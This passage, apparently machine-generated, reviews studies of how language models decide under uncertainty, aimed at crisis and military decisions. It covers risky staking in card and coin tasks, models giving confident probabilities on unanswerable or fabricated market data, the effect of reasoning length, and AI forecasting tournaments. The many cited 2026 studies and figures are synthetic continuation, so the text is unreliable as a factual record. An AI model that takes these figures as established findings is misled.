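That shift may overstate the instability, because the fitted model described the later choices too poorly to meet the study's standard. The words that replaced 10 and 90 per cent were also rough substitutes, which Qwen2.5-32B interpreted as about 32 and 68 per cent. The analysis used the adjusted odds, but the lotteries were no longer the same.

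Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with 360 people on three psychological tasks, with 120 people per task. In the first task, players drew cards from four decks for 80 rounds without knowing which deck paid best in the long run. All five models scored better than the people.

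In the second task, players knew the odds. A coin lay under one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players staked part of their score on its colour. People staked about 25 per cent when the boxes split 6 to 4, and much more as the odds improved. o4-mini and DeepSeek staked around 90 per cent whatever the odds, and had the highest scores. Staking nearly everything maximises the expected score. At 6 to 4, a stake of 95 per cent gains 19 per cent of the score on average, but four times in ten it loses almost everything. A government deciding whether to fight cannot count on further rounds to make up for such a loss.

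In the third task, players had to work out a rule for matching cards, and the rule changed without warning. The four models other than DeepSeek made more correct matches than people did, but their mistakes came mostly from continuing to apply the old rule, while people's were mostly random. These models were extrapolating on a small scale, and feedback soon corrected them. A model deciding about a first-ever event would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

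### Saying "unsure" and acting on it

A model can give a probability close to 50 per cent and still act as if it knew the answer. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 recent models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that nobody can know. The models gave a probability 6.5 per cent of the time when they had no data, and 54 per cent of the time when they were shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Yet the average distance of those probabilities from 50 per cent rose only from about 5 percentage points to 8.

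Even false data had this effect. In a separate experiment, the models answered 24.5 per cent of the time with a sparse panel, 37.6 per cent with a full and accurate one, and 36.8 per cent with a full one on which Aggarwal had invented or misdated every number. The models could read the panels, since they answered 99.9 per cent correctly in a further test on cryptocurrency prices, sport and weather when the panel did contain the answer.

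The averages conceal large differences between models. On unanswerable questions in that test, two OpenAI models always gave an answer, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 86 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. But on the panels in the fabrication experiment, Haiku answered 46 per cent of the time and Opus only 12.5 per cent. How often a model answered on one set of questions therefore did not reliably indicate how often it would answer on another.

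Aggarwal's broad measure of action counts a reply of "52 per cent" as a commitment, although a client would correctly take it to mean that the outcome was nearly a coin toss. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50 lowers the rate of action with the full panel from 54 to 7.5 per cent. When the models did lean one way, they were right only 36 per cent of the time. That may reflect a period when prices reversed, since there were only 40 cases and the models usually agreed with one another.

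The questions also had precedents, although their uncertainty was irreducible. Markets have a long record, which supports a probability of about one half. A question about the first use of a weapon would have neither a known answer nor a known probability, which may make a model either more or less likely to decline it.

The models recognised most of these questions as unanswerable when Aggarwal told them to consider that possibility first. They labelled 90 per cent of the full-panel questions as irreducible, then answered fewer than 1 in 100 of those. The instruction cut the overall answer rate from 54 to 10 per cent, while an equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 48 per cent.

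Training can have a similar effect. After training on 540 invented examples, mostly about dice, coins and timers, a small model declined all 40 original market questions. But this training failed when the required answer format left no room for reasoning. In one run of a variant, the model gave a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions. A command system that accepted only a yes or a no might remove the caution its designers had tested.

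More reasoning does not always help. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) built a set of 79 questions without a determinable answer, including forecasts of events that do not recur, invented scenarios and contests with an unpredictable opponent. Seven models answered a selection of them at five lengths of reasoning, producing 7,875 responses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17 points (95 per cent interval: 8 to 26), but caused no such drop on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in the more capable open models, weaker in the two leading commercial models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

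Scoring accuracy on a question with no settled answer requires a standard for what counts as a good answer, and the size of the drop depends on that standard. Bogdan's result is compatible with Aggarwal's, since a model may need some reasoning to identify a question as unanswerable but gain nothing from reasoning at length after that.

### Forecasting tournaments

AI systems have become very good at forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the forecasting site Metaculus's summer 2025 cup, and one built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots tied statistically. Ben Wilson's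 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) puts the professionals' lead at 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from its own benchmark, which compares models with people with exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line* objects that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human and AI, scored worse than the market price ForecastBench showed them, and that none demonstrably beat it. Matching the best people on such questions may therefore require little more than copying the market.

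These tournaments mix questions that have a track record with questions that don't. Typical questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 round asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which can be compared with many earlier quarters, and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by a certain date, which it had never done. No published study appears to score the two kinds separately. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with simple base rates on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, but divides the questions by subject and date. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also looks at subject and type of question. Bogdan's study includes one-off forecasts, but tests how the length of reasoning affects the answers.

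Bots and people could tie overall even if one group did much worse on questions without a track record. Suppose 80 of 100 questions have a track record and 20 have none. If the bots lead by 5 points on each of the 80 and trail by 20 on each of the others, the average difference is zero. It is equally possible that people do worse on the questions without a record.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* gave models news articles along with the forecasting questions. Their accuracy improved on some subjects but fell on others, partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events. This suggests that models might struggle in a crisis without precedent, where rumours and the latest events may be most of what a forecaster has.

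Before the outcomes are known, researchers could sort questions by whether forecasters can agree on a set of similar past cases, and later compare forecasters' scores on the two groups. This would test only part of the problem, because tournament questions tell forecasters which events to consider, so the scores can't show whether they would have thought of those events unprompted.
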